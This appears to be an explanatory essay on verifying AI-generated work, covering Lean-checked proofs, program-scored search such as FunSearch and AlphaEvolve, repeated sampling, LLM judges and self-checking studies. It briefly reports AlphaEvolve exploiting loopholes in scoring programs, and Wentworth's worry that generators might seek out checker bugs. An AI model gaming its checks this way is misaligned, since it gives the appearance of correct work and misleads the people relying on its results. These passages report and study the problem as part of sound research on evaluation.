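A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in its paper. If so, Lean has verified the theorem but not the paper's argument for it. They also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, though experts can still check the translation of a particular sentence.

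The Riemann hypothesis was unusually well prepared for computer checking. Its formal statement takes one line, and Loeffler and Stoll described their work on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before Alpöge's proof. The people who wrote the statement therefore had no reason to fit it to his argument. Much of the human effort behind the one-day verdict came years earlier, when mathematicians built and vetted Mathlib.

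### Search scored by a program

For some problems the candidate is a construction, and a short program can measure how good it is. In the *cap set problem*, for example, the goal is to find the largest set of points, in a grid with three positions in every direction, that contains no three points on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. Any two points lie on a line with exactly one other, so a program can check a set of 512 points in a fraction of a second by going through its 130,816 pairs and making sure that the third point on each pair's line is not in the set. The number of ways to choose 512 points from the grid has more than 700 digits.

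In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a valid set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. A person wrote the scoring program and left one function blank. A language model read some of the best versions of that function so far and wrote a new one. The system ran the new function, scored the set it built, kept the function if it worked, and repeated the cycle. Most of the model's suggestions were useless, but the scoring program could discard them automatically.

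AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the same cycle with stronger models and can rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. FunSearch used millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve's developers reported that thousands were enough. Sakana AI later reported that its system, ShinkaEvolve, needed only about 150 samples to find a record-setting way to pack 26 circles into a square. The scoring programs for such problems were already simple, so the reduction in samples came mostly from proposing better candidates and choosing more carefully which ones to build on.

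A score can still measure the wrong thing. When the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in 2025, it sometimes found loopholes in their scoring programs, and they had to write stricter ones. For example, if a program tested a condition only at a sample of points, a candidate could satisfy the condition there and violate it everywhere else. A final proof in Lean can rule out such loopholes, but only if someone can turn the construction into an exact statement.

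### What P and NP say about checking

The usual theoretical argument that checking is easier than finding comes from computer science. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as n² or n³ for a question of length n. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate that an algorithm can check within such a limit. One example is whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. If it can, a correctly coloured map is the certificate.

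Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though this was still unresolved when Computational Complexity discussed it in September 2026. If they are right, some questions have "yes" answers that are quick to check, but no algorithm can always answer those questions quickly. Checking would be easier than finding in this exact sense. The difference concerns how the work grows in the hardest cases, so a particular colouring or proof may still be easy to find.

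Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is an NP problem in a suitable formal system, because a computer can quickly check any proposed proof. If P equalled NP, and the algorithm for solving such problems were practical, computers could find any reasonably short proof without a long search. Generation would then hardly be a bottleneck in mathematics.

By definition, a problem is in NP only if its "yes" answers are easy to check. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth points out that this makes the usual slogan, that checking is easier than solving, much less impressive, and he offers a counterexample. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can check whether an arbitrary program halts. If a perfect halting test existed, someone could write a program that applied the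 test to itself and then did the opposite of what the test predicted, so the test would be wrong.

A customer who wants a program that halts doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. She can reject any that doesn't obviously halt, or require the generator to supply a proof that each candidate halts. For a program that takes no input, a complete record of a run that halts is such a proof, although the record might be too long to store. Either way, she rejects some good programs, so her true-accept rate falls, but her false-accept rate stays near zero. This is a good tradeoff when suitable programs are easy to write.

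Wentworth worries about generators that try to fool the checker, since they will search for whatever it misses. In Lean, such a generator could search for a bug in the kernel or for a statement that people misread. Requiring proofs works well against kernel bugs if several independent checkers agree, but catching misread statements still depends on careful people.

### Testing the verifier's law

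Jason Wei, an AI researcher, turned the difference between checking and finding into a prediction. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), he proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI on that task, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He lists five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
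- checking takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the verdict closely tracks quality
- solutions get a graded score, so that a system can tell better from worse

Wei's reason is that a system can learn from each verdict, so it learns faster when verdicts are quick and accurate. His example from AlphaEvolve meets all five conditions. The task is to fit 11 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible hexagon, and a program can compare valid arrangements by the size of the outer hexagon.

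Proofs in Lean meet most of the conditions once the statement is fixed, but they don't come with a graded score. The kernel accepts or rejects a proof, and a rejection doesn't show whether the attempt was close. Wei suggests averaging results over many problems, which helps when training a model. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes AI systems learning to write better Lean by trial and error in this way. But averaging doesn't help someone attempting a single conjecture. They can break the proof into smaller statements and check each one separately, but they have to guess which statements would lead to the result.

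The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports the law and shows that AI can sometimes do without the fifth condition. It also came sooner than most people expected. A week earlier, forecasters had put the date at 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The law is harder to test on unsolved problems because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". Guessing a random 128-bit encryption key is like guessing the PIN of a stolen bank card, but with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities instead of 10,000. Wei could answer that this task isn't possible to solve. But if nobody can tell which tasks are possible until someone has solved them, the law doesn't help predict which theorem AI will prove next.

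A reader's comment on the blog Computational Complexity suggests a better predictor, which is whether anyone knows a promising route to a proof. Mathematicians had already made progress on Navier–Stokes and had such a route for AI agents to explore, but the commenter knew of no serious route to settling P versus NP. A proof of either would be about equally easy to check. Stepanov's method gave Alpöge a route too, and he contributed part of the missing step himself. Good ideas about where to search raise the share of candidates that are correct, which a better checker cannot do.

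### Correct but not yet understood

ENTER.CO reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, called the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. Alpöge admitted in a footnote to his announcement that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. He later wrote that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* (2026).

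Proofs are easier to tidy up when checking them takes little effort. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with identical statements and about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six checkers he ran accepted the shorter version, after five hours. Shortening an informal proof can introduce a mistake that no reader notices, but here a machine could confirm that nothing essential was missing.

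Explaining the proof is slower. Michael Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide to it for number theorists, with help from several AI models. The second draft deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one inequality and some estimates, which it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright.

But people can come to understand a proof found by AI. AI also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Lean certified this proof too, and Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, reported the same month that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

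How much this matters depends on what people want from a proof. Many results in number theory were proved by assuming a generalized version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers this version for Dirichlet L-functions, an important family. Results that assumed only this case became unconditional at once, and people can use them without understanding the proof.

Mathematicians also want methods they can apply to other problems. Under the post on Computational Complexity, one reader complained that the AI solution of Navier–Stokes had not advanced science. Another asked whether Grigori Perelman had advanced science by proving the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the million-dollar prize problems to be solved. A third answered that he had, because his techniques for studying how curved spaces change have proved useful elsewhere. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contain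 equally useful techniques, but nobody will know until people or AI systems identify them and try them on other problems.

Human readers could easily become the next bottleneck. If one mathematician needed a month to digest each of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, reading them all would take 60 years. Experts can share the work, and AI can write explanations in addition to proofs. But Lean can't determine whether an explanation is good or which results deserve a month of someone's time, so people, or language models that imitate their judgment, again have to decide.

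## Repeated sampling: choosing one answer from thousands

For most questions people ask a language model, no proof checker can verify the answer, and the model's first answer may well be wrong. One remedy is to ask the same question many times and choose among the answers. The answers differ because the model picks each word, or piece of a word, partly at random from the likely ones. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks a less likely one.

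Developers have four common ways to choose an answer. If the answers are programs, they can run them on *unit tests*, which compare each program's output with the correct output for particular inputs. If the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, they can take a *majority vote* and submit the most common one. They can also rank the answers with a *reward model*, which is trained to score answers, or ask an *LLM judge*, an ordinary language model, whether each answer is correct. Voting takes almost no extra compute, while judging an answer can take as much as generating another one.

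### Ten thousand attempts at one problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage and the chosen answer change with the number of attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark 10,000 times. For smaller numbers of attempts, the researchers calculated how often a random subset of that size would contain a right answer. Coverage was 82.9% with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000.

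Three methods of choosing an answer all levelled off at around 100 attempts: majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement by any method was from 40.5% to 41.4%, and that method's selection gap grew from 42 percentage points to 57.

Voting stops improving because more attempts only make it more certain which answer is the most common, and that answer can be wrong. If a model gets a problem right 5% of the time, 10,000 attempts contain about 500 right answers, but these lose if the model gives one particular wrong answer 600 times.

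A reward model could in principle pick out a rare right answer if something in the answer shows that it is right. To check this, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the language model's explanations for correct answers to easier word problems, and found valid reasoning in 96 of them. Nearly all of the explanations were sound even on problems that the language model rarely solved, so a better evaluator could have used the reasoning as evidence that an answer was right.

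The coverage figures for MATH probably include some lucky guesses, though, because the researchers counted any attempt with the right final answer as correct. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with a single attempt and 57% with 10,000 attempts. It probably didn't reason its way to most of those answers. An evaluator that rejected a lucky guess because its reasoning was nonsense would be working properly, but the rejection would count as a missed correct answer.

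### Why coverage rises slowly for so long

In Iyengar's figures, ten attempts gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 61% coverage on MATH. Coverage would have been 96% if the model had its average 27% chance of solving every problem, but the problems vary widely in difficulty. If a model solved half of the problems 54% of the time and never solved the others, its average success rate would also be 27%, but ten attempts would solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so coverage would be just under 50%. Extra attempts are mostly wasted on easy problems, which the model has already solved, and on impossible ones.

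Between those extremes are problems that the model solves once in a hundred or once in several thousand attempts. A problem usually needs about 1/p attempts before a right answer appears, so going from 100 attempts to 10,000 mainly adds problems with hit rates between 1% and 0.01%. If hit rates are spread over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar number of problems. Brown and colleagues found that many of their results fit the curve

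**coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)**

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. The fit was good for most models and tasks but poor for some, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at proofs in Lean. The curve also can't show whether a model will ever solve a problem that it hasn't solved yet. All of the Pythia models had zero coverage on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, even after 10,000 attempts.

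Adding a second model has limited benefit because different models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems correlate at 0.80. Iyengar calculates that mixing the two would add 5 percentage points if their failures were unrelated, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. Together, 175 different AI systems solved all but 26 of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified.

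### When wrong programs pass the tests

Repeated sampling looks much better when unit tests are used to select the answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

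However, the same tests chose among the patches and decided whether an issue counted as solved. The 56% is therefore coverage, the share of issues for which at least one patch passed. A programmer would get that result only with tests that already define a correct fix, which people fixing a new bug rarely have.

The tests were also sometimes unreliable. For 11.3% of the issues, the same patch could pass on one run and fail on another, although the results were similar without those issues. On CodeContests, the tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution for 35 of 122 problems, often because a problem allowed several answers and the tests accepted only one.

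Tests can also accept wrong programs. The success formula implies that these false accepts limit what resampling can achieve. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan showed this in 2024, and also showed that the best number of attempts is often small.

Iyengar followed up this work using HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises whose extended version has many more tests. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this false-accept rate rose almost perfectly in line with ability. A weak model's wrong programs often fail on the first input, while a strong model's may fail only on an unusual one.

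This doesn't make the strong model a worse choice. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 1.5% of the weak model's wrong ones. If the weak model is right 10% of the time, its precision can't exceed 88%, however many attempts it makes. A model that is right 90% of the time does better with a single attempt and no tests. But anyone who upgrades the generator should measure the evaluator again, because the old error rates no longer apply.

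False accepts don't always limit success. On CodeContests, the example tests published with each problem rarely accepted wrong programs, but for most problems, none of the three models Iyengar examined wrote a correct program. A sensible policy there is to stop sampling on a problem once a program passes and use the saved attempts on other problems. In Iyengar's simulations, this raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

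### Asking more judges

When there is no test for checking answers, LLMs often judge them instead. Asking several times and taking the majority verdict can make the result more reliable, depending on how much the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers that one verdict accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that a majority of k verdicts accepts. Iyengar proves that, with plentiful candidates, asking k times lowers the precision ceiling on a problem exactly when

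**Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁**

Voting hurts if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This can happen because a majority vote amplifies whichever verdict is already more common. An answer that 75% of verdicts accept will almost always win a large vote, and one that 5% accept will almost always lose.

One of Iyengar's examples shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 60% of wrong answers are so plausible that judges accept them three-quarters of the time, while judges accept the other wrong answers only 5% of the time. A single verdict then accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over many verdicts accepts all the plausible ones, or 60%. If judges always accept the same nine-tenths of right answers and always reject the rest, voting doesn't change which right answers are accepted. With a hit rate of 40%, voting then lowers the precision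 ceiling from 56% to 50%. But if judges instead accept each right answer 60% of the time, a vote over many verdicts accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%, even though more wrong answers are accepted too.

Both patterns occur with real judges. On the earlier mathematics problems, from a set called MATH-500, asking the judge nine times instead of once lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average across problems hardly changed, so the extra verdicts were mostly a waste of money. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine verdicts made the judge accept a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. This raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

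If a verdict uses as much of the budget as an attempt, each verdict leaves room for one fewer candidate. In Iyengar's comparisons, always asking for nine verdicts was never the best use of a fixed budget. Never asking for more than one was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 percentage points on GPQA. A developer can find out whether one verdict is enough for a task by first having people label a small sample of answers.

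### Taking the top score

Many evaluators score answers, so a developer must choose between submitting any answer above a threshold and submitting only the highest-scoring one. With many candidates, the first rule's success rate is the share of answers above the threshold that are right, while the second's depends only on how often answers with the very highest scores are right. Submitting the top-scoring answer is therefore better if the evaluator is most reliable at the top of its scale, and worse if a few wrong answers get the highest scores.

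The cleanest comparison uses patches that one AI agent wrote for SWE-bench Verified, all scored by the same model. When there were two or more patches to choose from, submitting the highest-scoring one solved more issues than accepting patches that scored above a threshold, for every threshold Iyengar tried. But results with Weaver, a more elaborate evaluator, show that the advantage depends on the scorer and the subject.

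### Combining 33 weak evaluators

Weaver comes from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, whose title refers to the selection gap. Weaver combines 33 reward models and LLM judges, and its main idea is that they shouldn't all count equally. On the same questions, the best evaluators' success rates were up to 37.5 percentage points higher than the worst evaluators'. With plenty of labelled answers, one could weight each evaluator by how well it performs on them, but such labels are expensive.

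Weaver estimates the evaluators' accuracy mostly from how often they agree. If two of them make unrelated mistakes, the chance that both accept a candidate is

**p × t₁ × t₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂**

where t₁ and t₂ are their true-accept rates and f₁ and f₂ their false-accept rates. Anyone can count how often both accept, without knowing which answers are right. With 33 evaluators there are 66 unknown rates but 528 pairs, so a program can search for the rates that best fit all of the pairs at once. It then starts from the odds that a candidate is right, multiplies them by t/f for each evaluator that accepts it and by (1 − t)/(1 − f) for each that rejects it, and submits the candidate with the best odds.

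The equations alone can't distinguish evaluators that are usually right from evaluators that are usually wrong, since both groups would agree among themselves equally often. Weaver therefore discards the weakest evaluators and relies on most of the others being better than chance. It also needs some labelled answers to estimate p and to decide which scores count as acceptance.

In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, the majority vote 72.2%, and Weaver's choice 87.7%. Coverage was 91.9%. Weaver closed almost four-fifths of the gap between the majority vote and perfect selection, and did slightly better than a single answer from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model (86.7%). Simply averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave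 only 69.1%.

This judging required far more computing than voting does, so the researchers trained a small model to imitate the combined score. The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used less than a thousandth of the computing for evaluation.

The labelled answers helped most on the hardest questions. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, Weaver chose a correct answer 52% of the time with a standard threshold and no labels to tune it, 67% with labels for 1% of the data, and 73% with labels for 5%. This is a large gain for little human work, but the method still needs some labels.

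Iyengar's results with the published Weaver scores are less encouraging. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a choice based on LLM judges. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a choice based on a single judge's verdict. Iyengar used more of the GPQA questions, and the answers came from an older model, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that a developer should test an evaluator on the questions at hand, even if it has done well on similar ones.

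### Three ways to end up with a wrong program

A selection gap shows that a correct answer was generated but not chosen, but it doesn't show why. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) separates the possible causes when the answers are programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, wrote up to 500 programs for each task, along with the tests used to choose among them, usually about a dozen.

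The system can fail in three ways. All 500 programs may be wrong. A correct program and a wrong one may pass and fail exactly the same tests, so the results can't distinguish them. Or the results may differ, but the selection rule still picks the wrong program. The rule in this experiment, CodeT, looks for groups of programs that behave alike and pass many of the same tests.

To measure each cause, the researchers calculated how well an ideal rule would do if it always chose the best pattern of test results but couldn't distinguish programs with the same pattern. The table divides all tasks accordingly, and the last column is derived from their figures.

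| Benchmark | Correct program chosen | Lost to the selection rule | Lost to the tests | No correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (short exercises) | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| HumanEval+ (short exercises) | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| BigCodeBench (tasks using software libraries) | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |

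Galanti and colleagues describe BigCodeBench as limited mainly by its tests. The tests do account for 18.6 of the 25.6 percentage points in the selection gap, but almost exactly as many tasks had no correct program at all. On LiveCodeBench, the lack of correct programs was a bigger limit than everything else combined. A perfect evaluator would have raised the success rate there from 26% to 43%, and the other 57% of tasks had no correct program to select.

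The estimated share lost to the selection rule is probably too high. The ideal rule is based on knowledge of which pattern of results belongs to a correct program, while a real rule relies on a guess. When a model writes a wrong test, a correct program fails it, and the pattern alone doesn't show whether the program or the test is wrong.

Better tests are possible. When the same model wrote 50 programs per BigCodeBench task, choosing one with the model's own tests gave a success rate of 56.2%, while choosing with some of the benchmark's tests gave 67.8%. But a larger model didn't write much better tests. On the two sets of short exercises, replacing the 7-billion-parameter test writer with a 32-billion-parameter one changed the success rate by about a percentage point or less. The tests still left out the unusual cases where wrong programs fail.

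All of a model's attempts at a task can also fail for a trivial reason. When Galanti and colleagues ran a newer 27-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, only about a quarter of its answers put the code in the expected format, and the grader failed all the others. For roughly half of the tasks, none of the 50 attempts had the right format. A developer who saw only the low coverage might have bought a stronger model, even though a clearer instruction could have solved part of the problem.

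### Using a verdict to write a new candidate

If every candidate is wrong, choosing among them can't produce a correct answer, but an evaluator's reasons for rejecting them might help the model write one. The system in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) first judges a small set of candidates against a list of requirements. If none looks reliable, it asks the model to repair the best two using the recorded objections, and to write a third solution that takes a new approach. It then chooses among the best original candidate and the new ones that pass basic checks.

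Gemma 4 31B first wrote five programs for each LiveCodeBench problem. All five were wrong on 117 problems, and the system solved 18 of those. With Qwen3-32B, all five were wrong on 215 problems, and the system solved 7. But it also submitted wrong programs for 18 problems where Gemma had already written a correct one, and for 8 where Qwen had. Overall, it solved about as many problems as a perfect evaluator would have by choosing from the original five programs.

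Compared with a system that only ranked the original candidates, it did better in nine of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, worse in three and the same in four. Most differences were small, and the researchers ran each combination once. But some of those 25 rescued problems came from feedback, which makes evaluating hard to separate from generating, much as an experienced chemist's judgment does.

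### Which step to improve

The table brings together results from the different studies. "Lost in selection" means that a right answer was available but not chosen.

| Task, model and way of choosing | Attempts | Right answer chosen | Lost in selection | No right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B, majority vote | 10,000 | 43% | 55% | 2% |
| GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.3 70B, majority vote | 100 | 47% | 34% | 19% |
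| GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver | 100 | 72% | 9% | 19% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen 7B, the model's own tests | 50 | 56% | 21% | 23% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen 7B, some of the benchmark's tests | 50 | 68% | 9% | 23% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen 7B, published example tests | 50 | 34% | 3% | 63% |
| LiveCodeBench, Gemma 4 31B, LLM judge | 5 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek, the tests that define success | 250 | 56% | 0% | 44% |

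Selection misses the most correct answers when it relies on a vote among a very large number of answers. When answers are selected with good tests, most of the remaining failures are problems the model never solved. The same is true of Gemma's five attempts, because five attempts by a fairly reliable model are often all right or all wrong, so selection can make little difference. All of these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages are already dated.

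A better generator can reduce selection losses even when the evaluator stays the same, so a large loss doesn't prove that the evaluator is the best thing to improve. Galanti and colleagues compared Qwen models of different sizes on BigCodeBench, using the same visible tests and 50 attempts. Going from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters left coverage almost unchanged at around 76%, but cut the selection gap by about half, from 10.9 percentage points to 5.8. The larger model was right more often on each attempt, so a program that passed the tests was more likely to be correct.

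Longer reasoning had a similar effect. With 50 attempts on LiveCodeBench, a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length before answering had coverage of about 68%, compared with 65% for the ordinary version. But its success rate after selection was 64.6%, compared with 52.6%. The reasoning version used nearly seven times as much energy. With a smaller budget, the two approaches performed similarly. One long attempt solved 51.7% of the problems, and eight short ones, which used slightly more time and energy, solved 53.0%.

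## Language models as judges of their own answers, and training on a judge's scores

A developer who has no tests and no second model can still ask a language model to judge its own answers. The developer hopes that checking is easier than answering, so that the judgments add information the first attempt lacked. If the judgments do add information, the developer can also have the model generate many answers and train it on the ones it accepts, which is called *self-improvement*.

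### What a model gains by filtering its own answers

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation–verification gap as the gain in average quality when a model filters its answers by its own scores. With many answers to filter, the gap is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It is positive whenever the model accepts a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are then right, so the gap is 10 percentage points. If the model accepted 90% of both, the gap would be zero.

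A model can improve by training on its own filtered answers only if they are better on average than its unfiltered ones. Its answers must also vary, so that there is something to choose between, and training must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. Song and colleagues show that one round then improves the model by at least the gap in quality between filtered and unfiltered answers, minus whatever is lost in training.

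They measured the gap by having each model write 128 answers per question and judge each answer once. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models on two of their tasks. The Sudoku grids were 4 × 4.

| Parameters | Trivia answers right | Gain from filtering | Sudoku answers right | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
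| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On trivia, a model that has not learned a fact has little to check its answer against. Sudoku should be ideal for self-checking, because the model only has to confirm that each row, column and block contains every number once. The largest model nearly tripled its accuracy, but the smaller ones gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models couldn't reason well enough even for this check. A task that is easy to check in the computer science sense can still be too hard for a particular evaluator to check.

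On school mathematics, larger models gained more from filtering, relative to their room for improvement, but newer models don't follow this trend. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. The strongest models in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking themselves.

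Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The newer models had learned to check their work while solving the problem, so a second check added little. A gap near zero can therefore mean either that a model can't check its answers or that it has already checked them.

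### Checking a proof line by line

Many of these benchmarks score only the final answer, which can be right by luck, whereas a proof has to be right at every step. For Hard2Verify, a benchmark of proofs, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve recent problems from mathematical olympiads. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and found 58% of them correct.

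Each model then marked its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it marked a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving.

The comparison is a weak test, though. If a model got 58% of its steps right and then approved all of them, it would also mark 58% correctly. To score higher, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The experts also counted every step that depended on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a model that found one mistake could get several verdicts right. The result shows that the models' verdicts contained useful information, but not that marking a proof takes less ability than writing one.

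Other results from the benchmark suggest that judging a solution takes much of the same ability as producing one. Models that were better at solving hard mathematics problems were generally better judges, and the weaker judges approved nearly every step. When accuracy on right steps and accuracy on wrong steps are averaged, GPT-5 scored 87% and GPT-4.1 scored 56%, where approving everything would score 50%. For the small model gpt-oss-20B, more reasoning before each verdict raised a combined accuracy score from 60 to 71. Taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts hardly helped.

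### Recall and recognition

Recognising a name on a list is usually easier than recalling it, but not always. One older theory explained recall as generating candidates from memory and then recognising the right one, which implies that people can recognise every word they can recall. In 1973 Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson showed that people sometimes fail to recognise words they can recall. Volunteers studied words next to weakly related cues, such as "cold" next to "ground". When later asked for words related to "hot", they often wrote "cold" but failed to recognise it as a word they had studied. Many could then recall it when they saw "ground". So the cues a person has can matter more than the type of task.

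Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, looked for a similar difference between confirming and producing facts in language models. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and trained eight models on sentences stating them. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. With more training they could do both, and the difference mostly disappeared. Further training on unrelated facts brought it back, because the models' ability to produce the invented facts declined faster than their ability to confirm them.

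Commercial models showed the same pattern with real facts. They could produce and confirm recent share prices, but could do neither for most winning lottery numbers, which few people write about. Facts such as old basketball scores fell in between, and the models could confirm these more reliably than they could produce them.

Davidson and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob disagreeing about the score of a 2013 basketball game, with Alice right. GPT-5.4 gives the correct score about half the time when asked directly. When asked about each claim separately, it accepts Alice's and rejects Bob's 70% of the time, and does the reverse 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

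These percentages can't be compared directly, because a guess almost never gives the exact score of a basketball game, while a coin toss would settle half of these disputes correctly. The model might also reject Bob's claim because it has learned who won, even if it hasn't learned the score, and Alice's claim gave it the right answer. In the trivia experiment, by contrast, the models had to judge their own wrong answers, which they had found plausible enough to write. This may explain why Davidson and colleagues found a difference for facts and Song and colleagues didn't.

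A model can also keep confirming an outdated answer after it has stopped producing it. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and trained models on the new version, the models stopped producing the old answer but continued to confirm it along with the new one. The training data included no statement that the old answer had become wrong.

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues hypothesised that AI models can produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it, whereas people normally understand a subject before they can produce expert work in it. The models they tested often equalled or beat people at producing text and images but did worse than people at choosing between candidates or answering questions about them. The later experiments don't refute this hypothesis, because they compare a model's judging with its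 own producing. A model can judge better than it writes and still judge worse than a person who writes equally well.

### Mistakes a model misses in its own work

People judge their own arguments more strictly when they think a stranger wrote them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether language models do something similar. He planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. He defined a model's *blind spot* as the percentage by which its success rate drops when the mistake is in its own answer instead of the user's message. A model that recovered from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

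The models could correct many of these mistakes, but didn't when the mistakes appeared in their own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this blind spot by 89%. Tsui blames the training data, because typical example answers for these models contained no corrections, while those used to train reasoning models contained many.

Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes itself. When Tsui took real mistakes that models had left uncorrected and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4–11%. They may have missed most of the others because they didn't know enough to see the problem.

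Hiding who wrote something, for instance by having a model review its work in a fresh session, may therefore achieve little by itself. In *Cross-Context Review*, a small single-author study, Tae-Eun Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. The model found 27% of the errors when it reviewed the work in a fresh session and 28% after one review in the original session. A second review in the original session did worse than the review in a fresh session.

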